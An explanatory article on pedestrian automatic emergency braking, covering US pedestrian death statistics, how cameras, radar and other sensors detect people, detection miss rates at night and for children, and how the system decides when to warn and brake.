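# Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking: How It Works and What Crash Records Show About Pedestrian Deaths

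## What pedestrian AEB is and how pedestrians are killed

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB or PAEB) is a car safety system that detects a person in or near the car's path and brakes if the driver does not. Sometimes the braking prevents the collision, and sometimes it only slows the car before impact, which can mean the person is injured rather than killed. Pedestrian AEB is an advanced driver assistance system, meaning it helps a human driver rather than replacing one. Automakers now build it into most new cars sold in the United States, where 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024.

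The process from sensing to braking takes a few seconds at most. A camera, a radar or both watch the road ahead, and software searches their output for anything that looks or moves like a person. The software tracks that person, estimates whether the car will hit them, and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the closing speed. A car 20 meters from a pedestrian and closing at 10 meters per second has two seconds left if nothing changes. When the time gets short, the car warns the driver with a sound or a light. If the driver doesn't brake, or brakes too gently, the car applies the brakes itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group funded by insurers, describes the same sequence of warning and braking in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022).

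### Related systems

"AEB" alone often means a system that brakes for other vehicles. A car with such a system may not respond to someone on foot, so figures for AEB in general may not apply to pedestrians. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, links AEB to a 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes, in which one car runs into the back of another. The figure appears on NHTSA's page about the *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS), a data-sharing project between the agency and automakers.

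Forward collision warning only alerts the driver. It is usually the first stage of an AEB system, but on its own it leaves the braking to a person who may be distracted, drunk or too slow.

Softer hoods and bumpers matter only once the car has hit someone. NHTSA tests them by firing dummy heads at the hood and windshield area and dummy legs at the bumper and the front edge of the hood. It published its first results in September 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. The agency rates pedestrian AEB separately, under crash avoidance. The shape of the car matters too. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, cites an IIHS study that associated tall, blunt front ends with a 43.6% higher risk of pedestrian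 death than low, sloped ones. A car could do well on pedestrian AEB and badly at limiting injuries in a collision, or the reverse.

### Pedestrian deaths in the United States

US pedestrian deaths fell from 8,096 in 1979 to 4,109 in 2009. They then rose 85% to a peak of 7,593 in 2022 and have fallen each year since. The totals below through 2024 come from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), which draws on the federal database of fatal crashes, and the 2025 figure from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

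| Year | Pedestrian deaths | Share of all traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4,109 | 12% |
| 2010 | 4,302 | 13% |
| 2011 | 4,457 | 14% |
| 2012 | 4,818 | 14% |
| 2013 | 4,779 | 15% |
| 2014 | 4,910 | 15% |
| 2015 | 5,495 | 15% |
| 2016 | 6,080 | 16% |
| 2017 | 6,075 | 16% |
| 2018 | 6,374 | 17% |
| 2019 | 6,272 | 17% |
| 2020 | 6,565 | 17% |
| 2021 | 7,470 | 17% |
| 2022 | 7,593 | 18% |
| 2023 | 7,367 | 18% |
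| 2024 | 7,080 | 18% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 6,529 | 18% |

Many publications give 7,314 pedestrian deaths for 2023, but NHTSA later raised that first count to 7,367, as its *Pedestrians* (2026) explains. The agency's 2025 number is even less certain because it was scaled up from incomplete records. Jackson and colleagues project 6,732 deaths for 2025, but they use state counts, which run about 2% higher than the federal ones. States may include deaths that occur in parking lots or more than 30 days after the crash, which the federal database excludes. From 2024 to 2025, deaths fell 7% on the state counts and 8% on the federal ones.

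Between 2010 and 2017, pedestrian deaths fell in 24 of 30 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich and mostly European countries, according to a research brief from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2021). The United States had the largest percentage increase of the 30.

The same foundation later traced the American increase to urban arterial roads and to the hours after dark, as reported in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item from the association of state highway officials. Arterials are the main through roads of a town or region. They carry fast traffic, but unlike freeways they also have driveways, bus stops and ordinary intersections along them. Jackson and colleagues break down the 2024 deaths by type of road, leaving out the 90 for which the type is unknown:

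| Road type | Deaths in 2024 | Share of deaths | Share of these in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal arterials | 2,651 | 37.9% | 81.9% |
| Minor arterials | 1,756 | 25.1% | 74.8% |
| Interstates | 849 | 12.1% | 82.9% |
| Collectors | 815 | 11.7% | 69.4% |
| Local roads | 606 | 8.7% | 55.0% |
| Other freeways and expressways | 313 | 4.5% | 81.8% |

According to NHTSA, 76% of the 2024 pedestrian deaths across all roads happened in the dark, 20% in daylight, and the rest at dawn or dusk. NHTSA also reports that 84% happened in urban areas and 73% away from intersections. Jackson and colleagues found that the record noted no sidewalk in 62% of cases. The interstate deaths are a somewhat separate problem because many of those victims were stranded motorists, road workers, tow truck drivers or emergency crews.

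By IIHS's count, half of pedestrian deaths in 2024 (3,507) happened on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more, including 1,900 on roads with limits of at least 55 mph. Roads with limits below 35 mph accounted for 17%. Urban deaths tended to happen on roads with lower limits than rural deaths, and half of urban deaths were on roads with limits of 40 mph or less. Few of the drivers seem to have been breaking the limit. Police reported that a driver exceeding it contributed to the crash in about 8% of pedestrian deaths.

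These tallies are separate, so they do not show how many deaths had all these features. Still, the usual case is probably an adult killed at night on a main city road, away from an intersection. Children aged 14 and under made up 172 of the 7,080.

The crashes that kill pedestrians also differ from the ones that injure them. NHTSA estimates that 71,635 pedestrians were injured in 2024, about ten for every death. Jackson and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2024, turning vehicles hit pedestrians slightly more often than vehicles that were not turning, but only 1.1% of the turning crashes were fatal, compared with 11.9% of the others. When the pedestrian was crossing an expressway, 56.7% of crashes were fatal. The car's speed at impact probably explains these differences. The average risk of serious injury or death rises from 18% at 20 mph to 90% at 45 mph, according to IIHS's *Pedestrians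 and bicyclists*. A braking system that worked mainly at low speeds and in daylight could therefore prevent many collisions without reducing deaths much.

Pedestrian AEB suits the pattern of deaths in one respect, because it detects people ahead of the vehicle and the front of the vehicle is usually what hits them. In 2024, NHTSA counted 4,531 deaths in which the front of a car, SUV, pickup or van struck the pedestrian in a single-vehicle crash that began with that collision. That is 64% of all pedestrian deaths that year, and the true share is higher because the count leaves out multi-vehicle crashes and vehicles that police could not identify. Large trucks and buses account for most of the remaining identified vehicles.

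NHTSA estimates that 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes involved a driver with a blood alcohol level at or above the usual legal limit of .08 grams per deciliter, and that 27% involved a pedestrian at or above that level. Automatic braking has a fairly clear use when the driver is drunk, but it may be less able to help when a drunk pedestrian steps out suddenly or is lying in the road.

### How common the system is on new cars

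Pedestrian AEB spread quickly. In 2019, when IIHS made a good pedestrian rating a condition of its safety awards, the system was available on three in five vehicles IIHS tested. By model year 2021, it was available on nearly nine in ten. Those figures can include cars where the system costs extra, so the share of cars built with it is a better measure. MITRE, the nonprofit that analyzes the PARTS data, published that share for 14 driver assistance features in *2024 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). Pedestrian AEB was one of five that had passed 90% by model year 2023. The automakers in PARTS account for about 90% of new US sales.

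No law required this, and neither did the industry's best-known promise on automatic braking, a voluntary commitment that IIHS and NHTSA brokered in 2016. Twenty automakers agreed to put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles, by 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and by 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds, including heavy pickups and large vans. IIHS announced on December 2, 2026 that the automakers had met the final goal (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

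The standard was low and concerned collisions with other vehicles. According to IIHS, a car needed a forward collision warning that met some of NHTSA's timing requirements. Its automatic braking also had to cut its speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Those tests came from the institute's original vehicle-to-vehicle evaluation. IIHS lists no pedestrian test among the terms, so an automaker could keep the promise with cars that never braked for a person. IIHS gives its own ratings part of the credit for pedestrian detection, which seems plausible given the timing, though it is not a neutral judge of them. A federal rule that requires pedestrian detection is due to take effect in 2029, but NHTSA wants to delay it to 2031.

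Comparing the spread of pedestrian AEB with yearly death totals shows little about whether the system works. Deaths rose while it was going from an option to a near-standard feature, and then fell. New cars are only part of the traffic in any year, and the totals also depend on how much people drive and walk. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has no good national figure for miles walked. Researchers therefore mostly compare cars that have the system with similar cars that lack it.

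### KABCO and confidence intervals

Those comparisons rely on police reports, which in the United States grade injuries on a scale called KABCO. K means killed, A a serious injury, B a minor to moderate injury, C a possible injury and O no injury. The grade is normally a police officer's judgment, not a medical diagnosis, so the line between A and B is especially rough.

These studies also rely on limited numbers of crashes, so chance affects every result. A confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data, and if that range includes zero, the study has not shown an effect. For example, if a study estimates 20% fewer deaths, with an interval from 45% fewer to 15% more, the system might save many lives or none. Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so intervals for deaths tend to be much wider.

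## How the car detects a person

At 45 mph, a car takes about 2.5 seconds to reach an adult crossing the road 50 meters ahead. Before it can brake, it has to identify the object as a person and work out how far away they are and which way they are moving. In cars with both a camera and a radar, the camera normally sits behind the windshield and the radar lower down. The test car in *Study on Multi-Heterogeneous Sensor Data Fusion Method*, for example, had its camera at the top of the windshield and its radar in the front bumper, 18 cm above the road.

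### What the camera measures

A camera records the light arriving from each direction as a grid of pixels. It does not measure distance or speed. The farther away a person is, the fewer pixels they fill. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, calculate a person's height in the image as:

pixel height = (focal length × person's height × image height in pixels) ÷ (distance × sensor height)

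One thermal camera has a 14 mm lens and a sensor 8.16 mm tall with 480 rows of pixels. In its images, a 1.75-meter adult 50 meters away is about 29 pixels tall, and a 1-meter child at the same distance is between 16 and 17. The same geometry applies to visible-light cameras. A longer lens, or more rows of pixels on a sensor of the same height, would make the person taller in pixels.

A neural network then searches the image for people. Engineers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The network's first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as legs below a torso. The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It often produces several overlapping boxes for one person, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the rest.

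Older software detected pedestrians using features that engineers designed by hand. In *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Pop and Roman (2026) report that a leading method of this kind missed 68% of pedestrians in Caltech, a standard collection of street images, while an adapted neural network missed about 5%. The standard version of that network, Faster R-CNN, processes only about five images per second, so a car at 45 mph would travel 4 meters between results. A newer network, YOLOv8s, processes about 91 per second with a similar miss rate, although a car's computer may be slower than the hardware used in that test.

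With only one camera, the software has to infer distance. It can assume a typical height for the person and solve the formula above for distance, but the result is wrong if the person is taller or shorter than that. If the software mistook a 1-meter child at 50 meters for a 1.75-meter adult, it would place the child 87.5 meters away and overestimate the time to collision by 75%. The software can also use the point where the person's feet meet the road, since on flat ground a point lower in the image is closer to the car. This estimate is less accurate on hills, and a parked car may hide the feet.

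Two cameras side by side give a more direct measurement of distance, because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The distance equals the focal length times the spacing between the cameras, divided by the shift. This method is most accurate at short range. If two cameras like the one above were 20 cm apart, a person would shift by 3.3 pixels at 50 meters and 3.0 pixels at 55 meters, so an error of a third of a pixel would change the estimate by about 5 meters.

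### What the radar measures

Radar measures distance and relative speed directly. Most automotive radars transmit radio waves whose frequency rises steadily in short sweeps. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a slightly higher frequency than the echo's. The gap between the two, known as the beat frequency, grows with distance:

beat frequency = sweep rate × 2 × distance ÷ speed of light

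A radar echo from 50 meters away takes about a third of a microsecond to return. The wider the range of frequencies the radar sweeps, the better it can separate objects at different distances. *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (Deep, Held and colleagues, 2019) gives the smallest separation as the speed of light divided by twice the sweep's width in hertz, or 15 cm for a 1-gigahertz sweep.

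The radar measures relative speed using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency as the radar and the object move closer together or farther apart. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 10 meters per second raises the echo's frequency by about 5,100 hertz.

Radar range rarely limits pedestrian detection. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, an NHTSA report, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a Continental radar that has a range of up to 250 meters and updates about every 72 milliseconds. A Bosch radar in the same report has a range of up to 160 meters and updates about every 100 milliseconds.

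Radar's bigger weakness is measuring direction. The two production radars in *Experimental Evaluation of Radar Sensor Mounting Height on Vehicle Active Safety Systems* (Dusza, Ugarenko and colleagues, 2026) can separate objects about 1 degree apart. At 50 meters, 1 degree spans almost 90 cm, while one pixel of Arbez and colleagues' camera spans about 6 cm. Radar may therefore detect a pedestrian and the parked car beside them as a single object.

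People also reflect radar weakly. Engineers express the strength of a reflection as a radar cross-section, measured in square meters. Dusza and colleagues give typical values of 0.1 to 0.5 square meters for an adult, 0.05 to 0.2 for a child, and several square meters for a car. *Smart Spread Spectrum Modulated Tags for Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* gives a much higher value for a standard car, about 63 square meters, which would be roughly 800 times its figure for a pedestrian. The power of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so at that ratio a pedestrian would have to be about five times closer than the car to return an equally strong echo.

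A person's radar echo differs from a car's because of differences in size, shape and material, including the car's large metal surfaces. The Joint Research Centre's *Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans* (2013) reports laboratory measurements in which height affected the echo considerably, but clothing had little effect unless it was very thick. Rossman and colleagues measured the same dummies in ten sessions and found that echo strength varied between sessions. The adult dummy's echo varied most when it faced toward or away from the radar.

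Another limit of Doppler measurement is that it captures only motion toward or away from the radar, according to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026). So a person walking straight across the car's path has almost the same closing speed as a signpost. A walking person's swinging arms and legs add a distinctive pattern to the echo, which software can use to recognize them, but a person standing still doesn't produce this pattern.

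Reflections from the road can also interrupt detection. Some of the radar's signal travels straight to the pedestrian and back, and some bounces off the pavement on the way. When the two arrive out of step, they partly cancel, and the radar can lose the person for part of the approach. Dusza and colleagues drove toward adult and child dummies, a dummy car and a metal reflector at 30 km/h (19 mph) on a dry track, with radars mounted 20 to 120 cm above the ground. The pedestrian dummies were the hardest to detect. Road reflections caused the most trouble at heights of 20 to 40 cm, and 40 to 100 cm worked best overall. They made only two runs per setup, so the exact limits of these ranges are uncertain.

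### Combining the sensors and tracking the person

A camera shows what an object is and its direction, and radar gives its distance and closing speed. Combining the two, known as sensor fusion, can produce a better estimate than either alone, but it doesn't necessarily find more people. *CLOCs-R* (2026) describes a research design called CenterFusion, in which software takes each object found in the camera image, searches the matching wedge of space for radar echoes, and uses them to correct the object's distance and speed. This sharply reduced speed errors on a public driving dataset but improved detection only slightly. Radar could only refine objects the camera had already found, so a pedestrian the camera missed would stay undetected even if the radar returned an echo. Other designs merge the radar and camera data before deciding what is there, which could in principle detect some of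 those pedestrians.

The software then links detections from successive images into a track. It predicts where the person should be a fraction of a second later, looks for a new detection near that point, and corrects its estimate of their position and speed. Measuring sideways movement this way takes time. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 14 cm in a tenth of a second, which is only two or three pixels at 50 meters on the camera described above. The edges of a detection box can easily shift by that much when nobody has moved, so the software needs several images to distinguish walking from noise.

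Tracking also helps when a sensor briefly loses someone, because the software can keep predicting the person's position until the sensor detects them again. The software may therefore still track a person whom the detector misses in one image out of three. But misses tend to occur in consecutive images, because someone in dark clothes on an unlit road is about as hard to detect in one image as in the next.

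### The detection threshold

The software treats a box as a person if its score is above a cutoff, called the detection threshold. For example, the network might give a score of 0.9 to a pedestrian under a streetlight, 0.3 to one in the shadows and 0.35 to a mailbox. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would miss the person in the shadows, while a threshold of 0.25 would detect both people but also report the mailbox as a person. No threshold gets all three right because the mailbox scores higher than the person in the shadows, so only a better network or another sensor would help.

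Researchers often compare networks by their average miss rate over a range of thresholds, from those that produce one false report per 100 images to those that produce one per image. Even the strictest of these thresholds is far too loose for braking, because at ten images per second it would produce a false report every ten seconds. An automatic braking system therefore needs further checks, such as whether the object appears in several consecutive images and whether it is in the car's path. These checks remove many false reports, but they can also delay or prevent the response to a real person.

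### Causes of missed detection

At night, doubling a pedestrian's distance from the headlights cuts the light reaching them to about a quarter. Low beams also point downward to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they may light a distant pedestrian's legs but not the head and torso. The camera can use a longer exposure, which blurs movement, or amplify the signal, which adds grain. Either way, the person's outline becomes less distinct and the confidence score falls. Dark clothing makes this worse, and track tests of reflective clothing have had mixed results. At 45 mph, detecting someone 20 meters later leaves the car about one second less to respond.

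Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate part of the camera's sensor, so those pixels record only white. The light also scatters in the lens and windshield, which reduces contrast across the rest of the image. At night, a person crossing in front of an oncoming car may be in darkness right beside its headlights, and it is difficult for a camera to expose both correctly.

Raindrops on the windshield bend light and blur the camera's image, and a wet road adds reflections. Rain affects radar less because radar waves are about 4 mm long, thousands of times longer than those of visible light. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of sensors, rates cameras as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust and radar as very good. Rain can still degrade the radar signal, so Rossman and colleagues made no measurements during it.

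Mud, ice or road salt in front of the camera blocks some of the light and scatters the rest. The wipers can clear the windshield, but snow or mud may also build up over a radar in the bumper. The software can recognize a complete blockage fairly easily because the image stops changing. A thin film is probably harder to recognize because it weakens detection without stopping it. The proposal that led to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) called for a visual alert to the driver whenever a malfunction left the system below its minimum performance.

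When a parked car hides most of a person, the visible part may look more like background than a human body, and the confidence score drops below the threshold. Pop and Roman compare results on CityPersons, a set of street images from European cities. The adapted Faster R-CNN missed 13% of pedestrians who were mostly visible and 50.5% of those who were heavily hidden. Another network, CSP, missed 11% and about 49% of these groups, respectively. Detectors can also miss people in crowds, because the step that deletes duplicate boxes can delete the box around one of two overlapping people.

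Radar can offer some help when a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian, because radio waves can pass under the vehicle or bounce around it, as *Stabilization and Validation of 3D Object Position Using Multimodal Sensor Fusion* notes. But the radar then has to distinguish the pedestrian's weak echo from the parked vehicle's strong one. Even if the car detects someone the moment they emerge, it has little time to brake. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second takes 0.7 seconds to cover the last meter into the car's path, and in that time a car at 30 mph travels almost 10 meters.

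**Unusual postures and outlines.** A network is most reliable on people who resemble those in its training images. A wheelchair user is lower and wider than someone standing, and their legs do not swing. If few wheelchair users appear in the training images, the network will probably give them lower scores. A metal frame may reflect radar better than a body does, but a strong reflection does not identify the object as a person.

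Someone lying in the road has an even less familiar outline and is close to the ground. In Dusza and colleagues' tests, radars 100 to 120 cm above the road were worse at detecting low obstacles. Pickups often have their radar at about that height, so they may have particular trouble detecting a person lying down.

Children combine several of these problems. They fill fewer pixels, reflect radar more weakly and fit more easily behind a parked car.

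### Lidar and thermal cameras

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional set of points. It provides its own light, so it works as well on an unlit road as in daylight. It also measures distance without assuming how tall a person is. A nearby pedestrian returns many points, but a distant one returns so few that the person's shape is hard to make out, according to *Pedestrian Detection Using Multispectral Images and a Deep Neural Network*. Rain and fog scatter and weaken the pulses, so lidar works less well than radar in bad weather. It is also more expensive than the usual camera and radar.

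Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they need no light. A person stands out clearly from the road on a cold night, but the contrast shrinks on a hot day because the surroundings approach body temperature. Glass blocks this kind of infrared, so a thermal camera cannot go behind the windshield with the ordinary camera and has to be mounted outside, where it is exposed to dirt and weather.

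Arbez and colleagues compared thermal and ordinary cameras using 4,000 pairs of images from drives around Grenoble, France, by day and night and at air temperatures from 3.7°C to 30°C. They trained the same small network on each type of image and scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more people with fewer false reports. The thermal version scored 0.60 and the ordinary version 0.51. On another dataset, of surveillance images taken mostly in poor light, the thermal version scored 0.96 and the ordinary version 0.54. Some of the researchers work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors, and the two cameras had different lenses and resolutions. Still, the thermal version scored higher on every dataset when they trained and tested the network on the same one.

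### Error rates at night and for different people

Two studies measured how often networks miss pedestrians in such conditions. Both tested research models, not the systems in cars on sale, and used recorded images without radar or tracking. Their error rates are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a particular car would miss someone.

For *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026), Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues recorded 60 hours of low-light driving in Helsinki and neighboring Espoo. They marked 1,173 pedestrians by hand in about 1,400 test images. YOLOv11, a widely used network they had not trained on their own night images, found only 15% of the pedestrians, and about 40% of its detections were false. These figures are for the threshold that best balanced missed pedestrians against false detections.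 Two other ready-made networks found 15% and 13%. The test was hard because many of the pedestrians were far away and the camera's wide-angle lens made them look even smaller.

The researchers then used a thermal camera to help train the network. Software drew boxes around people in the thermal images and copied the boxes onto matching ordinary images, which produced 51,483 training images without human labeling. After this training, YOLOv11 still found only 21% of the test pedestrians, with about the same share of false reports. A carmaker could use this method to improve detection with ordinary cameras without putting a thermal camera in every car.

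*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight networks on four sets of street images from Europe and the United States. It counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, so they were relatively easy to detect. The table gives the percentage of people each network missed. The first four networks detect many kinds of object, and the last four were built to detect pedestrians.

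| Network | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 10.8% | 17.8% | 40.8% | 54.9% |
| RetinaNet | 12.7% | 19.0% | 41.9% | 62.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25.6% | 33.8% |
| ALFNet | 26.5% | 65.1% | 49.4% | 83.1% |
| CSP | 28.6% | 63.4% | 46.9% | 76.1% |
| MGAN | 27.9% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
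| PRNet | 34.8% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 93.0% |
| Average | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

Every network missed more people at night than by day, and more children than adults, but miss rates varied widely between networks. The best networks missed about 7% of adults at night, so detection can still work in the dark when the person is close and in full view. Li and colleagues did not compare false reports, so some networks may have missed fewer people only because they had lower thresholds for reporting a person.

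The result for children is consistent by day, but the night figures come from a small sample, with only 68 children in the main set of night images. Size probably explains much of the gap between children and adults, because children filled smaller boxes and the people the networks missed also tended to have small boxes.

Li and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone on average. In the US images, the only ones with enough variety to compare, the networks missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people. Three of the eight networks missed lighter-skinned people slightly but significantly more often. At night the networks missed lighter-skinned people about 3 percentage points more often on average, but this difference was not significant. Men and women had almost equal miss rates by day. At night the networks missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men,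 and the difference was significant for six of the eight networks.

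## How the system decides to brake

The system brakes for a person only if it predicts a collision, because a car on a city street constantly passes people on the sidewalk, and nearly all of them stay there. Several times a second, the software predicts where the car and the person will be over the next few seconds and checks whether they will collide. If so, it calculates how soon, and how hard the car would have to brake to stop in time. Depending on the results, the car does nothing, warns the driver, brakes gently or brakes fully.

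*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) sets out a simple version of this decision, for use in simulation. Every 0.2 seconds, the software goes through these steps for each pedestrian:

1. Predict the person's path from their current position and velocity.
2. Compute the probability that the person and the car will collide.
3. If that probability is above 0.5, compute the time to collision and use it to calculate a risk score.
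4. If the risk score is above 0.99, make an emergency stop.

Carmakers rarely publish their exact thresholds, so most of the values below come from research designs.

### Predicting whether the paths meet

The software uses the car's speed and steering to predict its path, a corridor about as wide as the car plus a margin. This is simple on a straight road, but on a bend the prediction can be wrong if the driver has not yet turned the wheel. If the bend has a radius of 100 meters, the road shifts sideways by 2 meters over the next 20 meters. A corridor that continues straight ahead could then cover part of the sidewalk and anyone standing there.

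For the person, the simplest prediction is that they will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction:

future sideways position = current sideways position + sideways speed × time

The car's and the person's paths meet if the person is within half a car's width of the car's center line when the car arrives. Small measurement errors make the person's predicted position less accurate the further ahead the system predicts. The 2019 simulation assumed a typical error of 0.2 meters per second in the person's speed, which would put the predicted position off by 20 cm after one second and 40 cm after two.

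People also change their minds while crossing. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), simulated pedestrians sometimes gave up a crossing after stepping into the road. They did so more often in dense traffic, which matches earlier findings about real people. In the human data behind the model, people started crossing sooner when an approaching car braked earlier and stopped farther away. Early automatic braking might therefore encourage someone to cross who would otherwise have waited.

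### Time to collision and required deceleration

Once the software predicts a collision, it has to judge how urgent the situation is. It can use the time to collision, or it can use the deceleration the car needs in order to stop before reaching the person:

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

For someone walking straight across the road, the deceleration needed to stop in time equals the car's speed divided by twice the time to collision. One second before impact, a car at 15 mph needs to brake at 3.4 meters per second squared (m/s²), which is moderate braking. At 30 mph it needs 6.7 m/s², which is hard braking. At 45 mph it needs 10.1 m/s², which is roughly at or beyond a car's limit on dry pavement. A system that used the same time-to-collision cutoff at every speed would therefore brake too early at low speeds or too late at high ones.

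Some designs combine the two measures. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) concerns cars that exchange radio messages, but its braking rule would work with ordinary sensors too. The car brakes when both of these are true:

distance to the crash ≤ stopping distance

time to collision ≤ a fixed limit, such as 2 seconds

The first condition makes the car wait until it needs to brake. The second prevents it from braking too early, when the danger is more likely to pass without braking. For example, gentle braking at 4 m/s² takes about 51 meters to stop a car from 45 mph, so the first condition alone would trigger it 2.5 seconds before impact. The 2-second limit delays braking until the person is 40 meters away, too close for gentle braking to stop the car. At 30 mph the limit makes no difference, because gentle braking doesn't need to start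 until 1.7 seconds before impact.

One reason for a limit of about 2 seconds is to avoid interrupting a driver who is already handling the situation. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) analyzes a driver who braked slightly for a person crossing the road. The time to collision was 2.9 seconds when the person entered the car's path and 2.1 seconds when they left it, so a system that triggered at 3 seconds would have intervened unnecessarily. This is only one example, and cautious drivers probably leave more time.

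*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) adds two conditions for emergency braking. The driver must not be accelerating, and it must be too late to steer around the obstacle.

### Warning, partial braking and full braking

Some systems have a stage between the warning and the automatic braking. If the risk increases after the warning, the car prepares its brakes to act faster, according to the *Collision warning system* section of a Volvo owner's manual.

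*Will it stop?* (2026) reports that, in measurements on production cars, the warning sounded a median of about one second before automatic braking began. An alert driver might just reach the brake pedal in that time, but someone looking at a phone probably would not. Once the braking started, it quickly became strong, and the cars lost most of their speed close to the target. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, often began braking much earlier and mildly at first.

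Other designs include a longer period of partial braking. In a simulation in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023), a car detected a crossing pedestrian 55 meters ahead. The software had calculated that partial braking should start at 67.6 meters and full braking at 41.1 meters, so the car immediately began to slow at 4 m/s². It recalculated both distances as its speed fell. When the remaining distance matched the updated full-braking distance, the car braked at 7 m/s² and stopped before reaching the person. Partial braking gives the driver more time to respond and is less disruptive if the prediction is wrong, but it has to begin earlier, when the prediction is less certain.

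The software keeps checking the situation after it has started to brake. If the danger passes, the car may ease off or release the brakes, as Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*

### Braking for someone who is still outside the car's path

Suppose a person is walking at 5 km/h (1.39 meters per second) toward the center line of a car's path, where the car will hit them. The car is 1.8 meters wide, so its path extends 0.9 meters on each side of that line. One second before impact, the person is 1.39 meters from the line, still about half a meter outside the path, and may be about to step off the curb.

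A car that is traveling at 30 mph and can brake at 7 m/s² has to start braking at almost exactly this moment. But the pedestrian can still stop, often within a single step, and then the car will have braked hard for someone who was never in its way. This can happen even when the sensors measure everything correctly, because someone about to stop at the curb can look just like someone about to walk into the road.

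If the software waited until the person entered the car's path, 0.65 seconds before impact, the car would be less than 9 meters away. Full braking would then slow it only to about 17 mph before it hit them.

The problem gets worse as speed increases. The table shows the latest moment at which the same car could start braking and still stop in time, and where the person would be then. It assumes the brakes reach 7 m/s² immediately.

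| Car's speed | Latest moment to brake | Person's position at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.48 seconds before impact | 0.23 m inside the car's path |
| 20 mph | 0.64 seconds | At the edge of the path |
| 30 mph | 0.96 seconds | 0.43 m outside |
| 40 mph | 1.28 seconds | 0.87 m outside |
| 45 mph | 1.44 seconds | 1.10 m outside |
| 55 mph | 1.76 seconds | 1.54 m outside |

Up to about 20 mph, the car can wait to brake until the pedestrian is in front of it. At 45 mph, it has to start braking while the pedestrian is still more than a meter outside its path. Brakes also take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car has to start even earlier. For each extra tenth of a second, a walking pedestrian is another 14 cm from the car's path, and a running one is even farther.

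### What causes false activations

A false activation is automatic braking when no collision is about to happen. A person who stops at the curb can cause one, and so can a bend in the road. The software may also mistake another object for a person or a car, and does so more often when the detection threshold is low.

Parked cars can also cause false activations. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency brake for a simulated self-driving car. The developers tuned it on recordings of earlier simulated drives, where most of the collisions were with slower cars ahead. With the first settings, it triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front-end collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 drives in which nothing went wrong. Most of these false activations came from cars parked along the curb. When a parked car appeared at an angle in the camera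 image, the box around it extended past its wheels into the self-driving car's planned path.

Those settings used a wide corridor, reaching 1.6 meters on each side of the center line. The pedestrian in the example above would have been inside it one second before impact. A wider corridor gives the car more time to brake for people who step out, but it also includes more people and objects that stay at the side of the road.

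A larger simulation shows that crossing traffic is harder to handle than a braking car ahead. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a backup brake for self-driving vehicles. When the car ahead braked, the system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the vehicle's path, the system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%). It braked in 799 of 71,497 crossing trials that needed no braking (1.1%).

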